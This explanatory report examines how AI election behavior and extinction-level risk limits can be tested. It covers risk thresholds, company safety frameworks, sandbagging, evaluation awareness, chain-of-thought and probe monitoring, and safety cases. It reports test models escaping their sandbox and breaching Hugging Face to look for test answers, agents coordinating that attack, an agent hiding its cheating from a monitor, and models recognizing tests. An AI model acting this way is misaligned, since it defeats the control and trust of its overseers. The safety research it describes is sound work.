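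Recommending a candidate is easier to observe than slant, but how often chatbots do it depends heavily on the length of the conversation, so a test that stops after one question will miss most of this behavior. ChatGPT explicitly recommended someone in 2 of 576 answers to the Princeton team's voting-advice questions before the election and in 34 of 616 afterwards. In a Yale study, about 2,500 people talked to chatbots as they liked. Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT suggested a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*. NPR's reporters got refusals at first, but four of the five chatbots they tried gave them a list after two or three prompts, including one claiming that the user was in a hurry.

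Some people would not fault a chatbot for telling a voter which candidate shares her priorities if she explains them and asks. Voting-advice websites have offered this service for years. Others, including the Brennan Center's Abdiaziz Ahmed, think a chatbot should only explain the candidates' positions.

Nobody has agreed on what counts as neutral. The midpoint between two parties moves when either party does, and it differs between countries. Giving each side equal space can also conflict with accuracy. The Brennan Center credited chatbots for rejecting claims of rigged voting machines, but Lawrence Norden, one of the study's authors, says in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that the president repeats many falsehoods about elections. A chatbot that corrects them could look biased on a scale that measures only which side an answer favors.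 Anthropic's paired requests and Princeton's comparison of memory settings avoid part of the problem because they test whether a chatbot treats two requests or two users differently, which doesn't require a neutral reference point. However, a chatbot with the same slant toward everyone would pass the Princeton comparison.

### Verdicts and the limits of testing one model

The demand for correct voting information is *testable but not met*. Answers can be checked against official records, and the States United result suggests that developers can make chatbots answer common questions correctly, but in October popular chatbots were still giving voters wrong deadlines. The demand that AI tools refuse to fabricate election evidence is also *testable but not met*, because image tools produced fake evidence, even though chatbots' written answers to conspiracy claims were sound.

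"No undue persuasion" is *not yet testable*. Researchers can measure how much a chatbot changes people's views and how many of its claims are false, but they have no agreed test for whether the influence was improper. Political neutrality is also *not yet testable*, although narrower requirements are, such as giving equal help with opposing requests or never recommending a candidate. Evidence from Yale and NPR suggests that most leading chatbots would break a rule against recommending candidates if a legislature or company adopted one.

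Each of the four verdicts concerns what one system does, but civic integrity also depends on how many people see an answer and what else they read. A chatbot with a low error rate can do more damage than a less accurate one if it gives millions of people the same wrong deadline. The Talarico video passed from a fabricator to a social network and then to search tools, so no single company's test could have covered every step.

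The EU's Digital Services Act addresses some of this. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users, once designated by the European Commission, must assess each year whether their services could harm civic discourse or elections, and must reduce the risks they find. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Unlike Twitter's old policy, this duty remains even if a platform's owner wants to drop it. In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of such risks in Romania, where the constitutional court had annulled the first round of the presidential election. The duty could also apply to chatbots, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. But the act does not define a measure of civic discourse, so each company must first decide what counts as harming it.

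## Turning avoidance of extinction into risk limits

Engineers usually set limits for rare accidents by studying past ones, but human extinction has never happened, and if it did, no one would be left to record it. Researchers therefore can't learn from each failure as they can with a chatbot, whose mistakes they can count after one election and test for again before the next.

Humanity's long survival is weaker evidence of future safety than it seems. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) applies Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of a first failure after n successes at 1 / (n + 2). Humanity has gone about 100 centuries without a natural extinction event, so the rule gives at most about 1% for the next century. But there was no advanced AI in those centuries. Also, anyone able to examine the record must belong to a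 species that survived, however dangerous its past was.

Extinction could also result from the combined work of separate groups. Critch and Krueger imagine that one group runs a powerful AI system that lacks some key ability, and another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The system learns about the algorithm, adopts it and becomes impossible to stop. Someone testing either group's work alone might have found nothing wrong.

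### From the 2023 statement to "Pacing the Frontier"

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement made the concern harder to dismiss, but it specified no action, so a company could not comply with it or violate it.

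The calls of 2025 were more specific. In September, during the UN General Assembly, the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's letter called for a ban on superintelligence until the letter's two conditions were met.

"Pacing the Frontier", the AI employees' statement of July 2026, calls only for the tools to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagree about what should follow. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Zvi argues that leaving out the existential threats let people sign without endorsing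 a particular view of them.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. That is close to Critch's definition of legitimizing a demand. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement. OpenAI's later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, lists pacing as a goal but defers concrete proposals.

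None of these texts contains a limit that an engineer could test. A limit could apply to the probability of catastrophe, to what a model can do, or to whether people could still stop the technology after deployment.

### A tolerated probability

Other industries state how much risk they accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. For a British nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

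Suppose, purely as an illustration, that governments set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for extinction caused by AI, and that the world has 100 deployments of powerful systems. If each has the same independent probability p of causing extinction in a year, then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 1/10,000

and p is about 1 in a million.

The limit would hold even if the deployments were not independent, because the chance that at least one of them causes extinction cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. But the calculation assumes that the 100 deployments account for all the danger, including that from models that companies use only internally or that thieves steal. It also assumes that each estimate includes what a system might do in combination with the other 99, and that the number of deployments stays at 100. If it rose to 1,000, each share would fall to 1 in 10 million, and a regulator would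 have to tighten the limit on existing products to make room for new ones. Equal shares are also a political choice, since they give a translation tool the same allowance as a model that can design viruses.

US launch regulators once faced a similar problem on a smaller scale. They set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure during a rocket launch, then later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, roughly the sum of the three.

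The illustrative limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is also less strict than it looks. Over a century it would allow a total risk of about 1%. For any one person, it equals the level at which British nuclear risk becomes unacceptable, but extinction would kill everyone at once, and regulators are usually stricter about accidents that kill many people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The illustrative limit for extinction is at least 100 times higher than those probabilities.

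Many developers assess marginal risk, the increase over some baseline, instead of stating the total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they choose their baselines inconsistently. Some baselines can make the limit ineffective. If every new model is allowed to add 10% to the risk from the most dangerous model already available, ten releases in a row could multiply the risk by 2.6 without any company breaking its rule.

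A limit based only on the probability of extinction is *not yet testable*, mainly because nobody can reliably estimate such small probabilities. A strict limit would also tempt companies to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use tolerated probabilities to help decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards, and then rely mainly on tests of those capabilities.

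### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is an ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Most company frameworks have thresholds in three areas:

- **Weapons uplift:** how much a model helps someone to make a biological, chemical or similar weapon.
- **Cyberattack:** whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in well-defended computer systems.
- **Automated AI research:** whether a model can do the work of the people who build models, which could bring the other dangers sooner than anyone is ready for them.

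To derive such a threshold from a tolerated probability, a developer needs a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI system's ability to a harm. In an example with invented numbers, ten groups a year try to build a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 10,000. If society will accept an increase of at most 1 in 20,000, the threshold is the point at which an AI system makes each group 50% more likely to succeed.

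With 100 such groups, the same increase would allow the model to improve each group's chances by only 5%. Intelligence agencies may have some idea of how many groups there are, while the developer knows the model best, so neither can do the calculation alone. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that harm was.

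Laws often start from a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. It is easy to measure and forecast, but it is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to identify models that need closer examination.

### Prepotence

Critch and Krueger suggest looking at a property of the technology itself. They call an AI system prepotent if its deployment would meet two conditions:

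- It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of humans living at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if they all agreed that they should.

A prepotent system need not be superintelligent. A virus can kill a much more intelligent animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and Critch and Krueger think that fast enough self-replication could similarly make an AI system prepotent. A system could also be prepotent if it could outdo the world's scientists and engineers, or manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources.

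Critch and Krueger connect prepotence to extinction with what they call the Human Fragility Argument. People need a narrow range of temperatures, clean air, liquid water and complex food, while machines can already operate on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore make it uninhabitable for humans, and a prepotent system would by definition make large changes that nobody could undo. They accept that enough care might make such a system survivable, but they know of no theory that could establish how much care is enough.

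The rule "Deploy no prepotent system" expresses the demand better than a list of dangerous skills, because it concerns whether people keep the power to correct a mistake. But it is not yet testable, since the only direct test of whether humanity could stop a system is to deploy it and try. Critch and Krueger also leave open whether a system "brought about" the outcome if it built a second system that made the planet uninhabitable.

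The second condition also leaves a gap, because a technology is not prepotent if everyone could stop it by acting together, even if they never agree to do so. ARCHES acknowledges that humanity could die out this way, despite having the power to prevent it at every point, but mostly sets the case aside. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" express a similar worry, writing that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone.

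### What the laws and company frameworks require

Lawmakers and companies have mostly written rules about catastrophes much smaller than extinction.

| Rule or policy | Harm in view | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (voluntary) | Large-scale harm from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or manipulation | Developers set risk tiers and proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable |
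| California's SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Closely follows California's definition | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Safeguards before release at the High level, and during development as well at Critical |
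| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Catastrophic harm, including from chemical and biological weapons | Safeguards, regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, a delay |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025 version) | Severe harm from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research or loss of control | Tighter security and a safety case before release |

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The two state laws start at 10²⁶. None of the three sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. California requires a developer to explain how it sets and assesses its own thresholds, so the state can penalize a company that breaks its published framework but not one that publishes a lenient framework and follows it. The European Commission can go further and order a model off the EU market.

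The smaller catastrophes are a sensible proxy for extinction in one respect. An incident that killed everyone would also kill more than 50 people, so it cannot be more likely than an incident that kills more than 50. If a developer could show that an incident with more than 50 deaths was very unlikely, it would have shown the same for sudden extinction.

AI companies' safety frameworks seldom specify how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 4% on setting a risk tolerance. The company said it would not tolerate certain risks of "severe harm" but did not define the phrase, and it had no criteria for accepting the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

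### Threshold decisions in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under the company's framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, a model is at that level if, without human help, it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

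OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions, including during training, before it was sure the model had reached the Critical level. Treating "cannot rule out" as a trigger is cautious because uncertainty then leads to more safeguards. On September 1 the company confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began a limited release. Reaching the highest level therefore led to tighter controls but did not keep the model off the market.

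Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was also rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. Much of the text dated from 2023, so a revision was reasonable, but a company is not firmly bound by a limit it can rewrite on reaching it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the added monitoring at about 20%. In November OpenAI published separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now runs without an internet connection and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

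The break-in named in Constantin's title involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, not Astra. In July, during an internal test of hacking skills, the two models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For the test, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse dangerous requests. They exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, apparently to look for the test's solutions at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not classed either model as Critical, so a model below the top threshold can still do real damage if the company's containment is weak.

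Anthropic has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and for new ones that could be far more destructive (CB-2). Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model therefore needed the CB-1 safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, but not the stronger CB-2 set. These decisions depend on tests and expert judgment, and the boundary between the two thresholds is hard to locate because nobody can safely try to make a new weapon.

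### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic began with a stricter rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The original version, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

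Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do alone. Anthropic would now delay development if it had a significant lead and saw a significant risk of catastrophe, but it no longer promises to stop if close competitors continue.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, that the company was responsible for this, and that some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work. A critic who replied on the website LessWrong objected that Anthropic employees had told him in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to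 it.

A pause by one company might achieve little if its competitors carried on, so the new policy may be a more honest description of what Anthropic would have done anyway. But like Twitter's civic integrity policy, the old pledge lasted only as long as the company chose to keep it. It would have mattered most when it was hardest to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it as competition intensified. By July the policy had reached version 3.4.

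### How large is the risk?

Where to set a threshold depends partly on how likely catastrophe is, and informed people disagree widely about that. In a 2016 survey that Critch and Krueger cite, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, from machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers again found a median of 5%. But the people who build a technology are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects on society.

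In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared experts with superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Spread evenly over 78 years, these figures come to about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 a year. The experts' figure is about four times the illustrative limit of 1 in 10,000, and the superforecasters' is about half the limit.

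The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policymakers should not use such numbers, because there are no comparable past events or tested theory to base them on. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. They want governments to make society more resilient, and they warn that drastic limits on who may develop AI would concentrate power. The Hugging Face break-in counts somewhat against their confidence in ordinary methods of control, since a leading developer failed to contain its own test, but it is not evidence that extinction is likely.

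At the other extreme, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, holds that no present plan for building superintelligence is acceptable. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that developers do not understand how their systems work and have no robust way to control them, so continuing is likely to lead to human extinction. They want governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous development everywhere, and eventually to use it to halt that development, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances while preserving access to today's safe applications.

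On MIRI's view, a developer should not deploy superintelligence under a risk limit of 1 in 10,000, because it cannot show that it meets the limit. People who find MIRI's forecast much too pessimistic can still accept part of its program. Barnett and Scher argue that the means to stop AI development would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability, and the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for something similar without agreeing on the size of the risk.

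### What capability thresholds miss

Developers usually apply a capability threshold to one model at a time, but Andrew Critch thinks existential risk is most likely to come from competition among many AI systems and the people behind them. Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* describes his view that this competition causes harms that no company has a commercial reason to prevent. Critch and Krueger compare this to the "flash crash" in financial markets in May 2010, which arose from interactions among trading programs with competing owners.

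The Hugging Face incident was partly a failure of this kind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Testing one agent alone could not have revealed this behavior.

Small risks also add up when they are repeated many times. Critch considers an operation that AI systems carry out a million times, each time with a small chance of catastrophe. To be just 55% sure that all million will be safe, one has to be about 99.99994% sure that each one will be.

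People could also lose influence slowly, without any incident. In the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Krueger and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to human needs, and each step may look like an ordinary gain in efficiency. Critch had similarly warned in 2020 that machines that cooperate better than humans do could gradually exclude them.

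This could happen without any model crossing a weapons or hacking threshold. California's law would not cover it either, because its definition of catastrophe requires a single incident. The requirement that humans keep enough influence to change course is *not yet testable*. Governments could track the share of income that goes to human labor, or how often officials overrule an AI system's advice, but nobody knows what level of either would mean that people could no longer take back control.

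## Showing that a system stays within a risk limit

Even if governments agreed on a limit for catastrophic risk, a developer would still have to show that its system stays within it. The simplest evidence is a clean record, in which the developer runs the system many times and sees no failures. Suppose every trial has the same probability p of failure and no trial affects another. The chance that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes, the highest failure rate that the record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which

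(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n when that limit is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

In Critch's example of a million operations, being 55% sure that all of them are safe requires each one to be about 99.99994% safe. That is a failure rate of about 6 in 10 million, and by the rule of three, demonstrating it takes about 5 million trials without a failure. A single failure during testing would raise the number of trials needed to about 8 million. Being 99% sure, instead of 55%, that all million operations are safe would require about 300 million trials without a failure.

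Working around the clock on one-hour tasks, 10,000 copies of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser) could complete five million trials in about three weeks. But the rule of three requires independent events with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out, and an agent's tasks meet neither condition.

### Why a clean record can mislead

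Trials are representative if the system is as likely to fail in them as in real use. Critch asks how anyone could know that an operation is safe to perform a million times after it was safe the first 1,000 times in a controlled setting, if the setting keeps changing. Suppose one real task in 10,000 is of a kind that the testers never thought of, and the agent fails at half of those. Its failure rate in use is then 1 in 20,000, more than 80 times the maximum that the 5 million failure-free trials seemed to support, and repeating the same tests would not reveal the problem.

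OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work alone for very long periods misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and restored access under closer monitoring. One cause was that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, which tests made of short tasks were very unlikely to reveal.

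Failures are not independent, because copies of a model share the same flaws. Rerunning a scenario adds less information than running a new one. In the extreme case where every run of a scenario ends the same way, 5 million runs spread across 5,000 scenarios count as only 5,000 trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 0.06%, a thousand times the intended limit. Deployed agents may also read each other's messages and work on the same files, so one agent's failure can cause others.

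A realistic trial of extinction risk would be too dangerous to run. It would also take too long, since confirming the illustrative limit of 1 in a million per deployment per year would require 3 million deployment-years. Developers therefore collect indirect evidence about whether a system has a dangerous capability and whether it has a dangerous disposition, meaning a tendency to cause harm when it has the chance.

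### Capability tests and hidden ability

If a disaster requires a particular skill, a developer can rule it out by showing that the model lacks that skill. Testers give the model tasks that a dangerous model could do and check whether it fails. But a model may fail despite having the skill. The testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, which researchers call under-elicitation. The model might also underperform deliberately, which is known as sandbagging.

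*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, describes a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform under certain conditions. The other team tried to identify the underperforming models but could not do so reliably. Further training was much better at recovering the hidden ability, and training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the underperforming models to full performance.

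This result is encouraging for a developer who mainly wants to measure a model's abilities. The training is less useful for detecting a model that hides them, because it sometimes improved the honest models too. It also requires a correct demonstration, which testers may not have for the most worrying tasks, such as a new kind of cyberattack. The models in the contest hid their abilities because researchers had taught them to. The training might be less effective on a model that had learned to do so in some other way.

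### Models that recognize a test

Researchers test a model's disposition to misbehave by giving it opportunities to do so and counting how often it does. In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, looked for covert actions, such as withholding information that mattered to the user's task. They also trained models to read and reason about written rules against such behavior. After this training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations that differed from the training.

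That is a reduction of about thirtyfold, but part of it may come from the models recognizing the tests. Their written reasoning often included references to possibly being evaluated, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. A measured rate of 0.4% would then mean a rate of 2% in the tests it doesn't recognize.

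In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given one example from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test example as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but models may also get better at detecting the remaining differences.

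In a September 2026 essay, OpenAI wrote that rewarding aligned behavior during training can be very effective in the average case. It added that future systems must keep to human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. A behavioral test can't easily check this, because the model may always suspect that someone is watching.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A second model can read this reasoning and flag a stated plan to cheat. In a 2025 study at OpenAI, Baker and colleagues monitored a coding agent that sometimes got around its tests instead of solving the problem. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning caught 95% of these cases, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%.

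The method depends on the model continuing to write down the reasoning that matters. When Baker and colleagues penalized the agent for reasoning that looked bad, it learned to cheat without mentioning the cheating in its reasoning. Developers can avoid creating this incentive by keeping automated graders from seeing the step-by-step reasoning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes OpenAI guidelines of September 2026 that would do this.

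A model's written reasoning can also become less informative as models improve. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was more willing than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety limits but much harder to monitor through its chain of thought, partly because it can complete many tasks with less written reasoning. This gave OpenAI less evidence for checking Astra's better results on behavior. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was becoming less effective as models grew more capable.

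Other reports are more worrying but have weaker evidence. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays a claim by Axios's unnamed sources that some advanced internal models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It argued that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the models.

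### Looking inside the model

Interpretability can be used to check a model whose stated reasoning differs from its internal computation. The UK AI Security Institute distinguishes using it to detect misalignment (where a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend) from using it to remove misalignment. Karvonen and Marks took the second approach when they edited hiring models to remove bias.

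Detection often uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the lists of numbers that Karvonen and Marks edited. If h is such a list, the probe calculates

score = w · h + b

and raises a flag when the score is high. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b by training the probe on examples of honest and deceptive text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tried this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). With the cut-off set so that the probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive responses in their tests.

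They still judged that the probes were not a robust defense, and base rates help explain why. If one response in 100,000 is deceptive, and the probe catches 97% of those but also flags about 1% of honest responses, only about one flag in 1,000 will be correct. The training examples are also a weakness, because researchers know which responses are deceptive from having set up the deception themselves. Nobody has a verified collection of cases in which a model deceived people for reasons of its own.

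False alarms matter less if another system can check them, and OpenAI now uses probes this way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that classifiers check the model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

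OpenAI tested the expanded system on its records of the Hugging Face break-in. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Replaying a known incident is a fairly easy test, because the designers had already seen what went wrong.

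In another incident on September 20, a model in training reached the internet through a faulty network setting. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it took about two and a half hours to stop the run. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The monitoring alerted people quickly, but a more harmful action could have been over long before they stopped the run.

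### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer may be able to predict a rare failure from a sample too small to contain one, using a method proposed in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic. Recording only whether a model gave a harmful answer leaves out how likely each question was to produce one, which might be 1 in 1,000 for one question and 1 in a billion for another. Researchers can calculate the probability of a specific piece of text directly from the model, and can estimate the probability of a broader kind of behavior by asking the same question many times.

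The method then looks at how the highest probability grows as the number of questions increases. If p is the highest probability among n questions, Jones and colleagues found that it roughly follows

−ln p = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants estimated from the test data. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 1 in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The value of −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 questions will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer who had seen no harmful answers at all in the first 1,000 questions would have reason to expect some later.

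Jones and colleagues forecast the risk for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This improves on the rule of three, which gives only an upper limit and doesn't account for near misses.

It still assumes that later questions come from the same source as the test questions. People who set out to misuse a model will search for the worst question, and the test won't reveal misbehavior that occurs only in situations it leaves out. Developers can reduce the mismatch by drawing test cases from actual use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misaligned behavior based on simulations of the work OpenAI staff give to Codex, the company's coding tool. These forecasts are most relevant to the same staff doing similar work.

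### Proof and the world model

A mathematical proof could cover situations that no tester thought of. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a proof that the system meets it. In one form, the proof would establish that

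P(the specification holds, according to the world model) ≥ 1 − ε

with ε as small as the risk limit requires.

Writing such proofs used to take experts a lot of time, and language models are reducing that time. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and on 27% in Lean, which mathematicians use for proofs. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

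These proofs, however, are about programs, whose behavior follows from their code. Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that nothing comparable exists for the physical world. Proving that a new molecule will not harm people would require an accurate model of the human body and detailed data about the bodies in question, because a logically valid proof based on a wrong model can still fail to protect anyone.

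Dalrymple and colleagues expect the world model to be imperfect. They suggest it could represent its own uncertainty and err on the side of caution, and that developers could start with narrow tasks whose effects are easier to describe. These measures answer Dickson for some engineering problems but not for extinction, because developers can only check a model of society or biology against observations, which will lack the rare events that matter. Proof is more promising for the software around an AI system. A developer could prove that a program that isolates an agent blocks certain kinds of access, although that proof would also assume that the hardware behaves as described.

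### How a safety case joins the evidence

No single method is enough, so a developer has to combine several. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes three main ways to argue that an AI system is safe enough: it can't cause the harm, safeguards would prevent the harm, or it has the capability but wouldn't use it.

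Here is a short invented example of the first kind:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot break into a well-defended computer network without human help |
| Argument | Every such attack requires skills that the model lacks, and the tests would have revealed those skills |
| Evidence | The model failed against all 300 practice networks, even after training on examples of successful attacks |

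By the rule of three, the 300 failures show at best that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time. A model with a 1% success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 independent attempts, so the tests don't justify saying that the model "cannot" succeed. The developer would have to run more tests or limit how many attempts the model can make.

A stronger criticism is that the tests might not have revealed the skills. A model that was holding back would also produce three hundred failures. The extra training is meant to rule this out, but it may not work on every model, and someone could later connect the model to better tools. In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers could not rule out either that it could cause a catastrophe or that it could strategically underperform on tests. A capability argument would fail for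 such a model, so the case would have to rest on safeguards or on the model's disposition.

The chance that the argument itself is wrong also limits what a safety case can establish. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made this point about other extreme risks in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). In simplified form,

total risk = P(sound) × risk if sound + P(flawed) × risk if flawed

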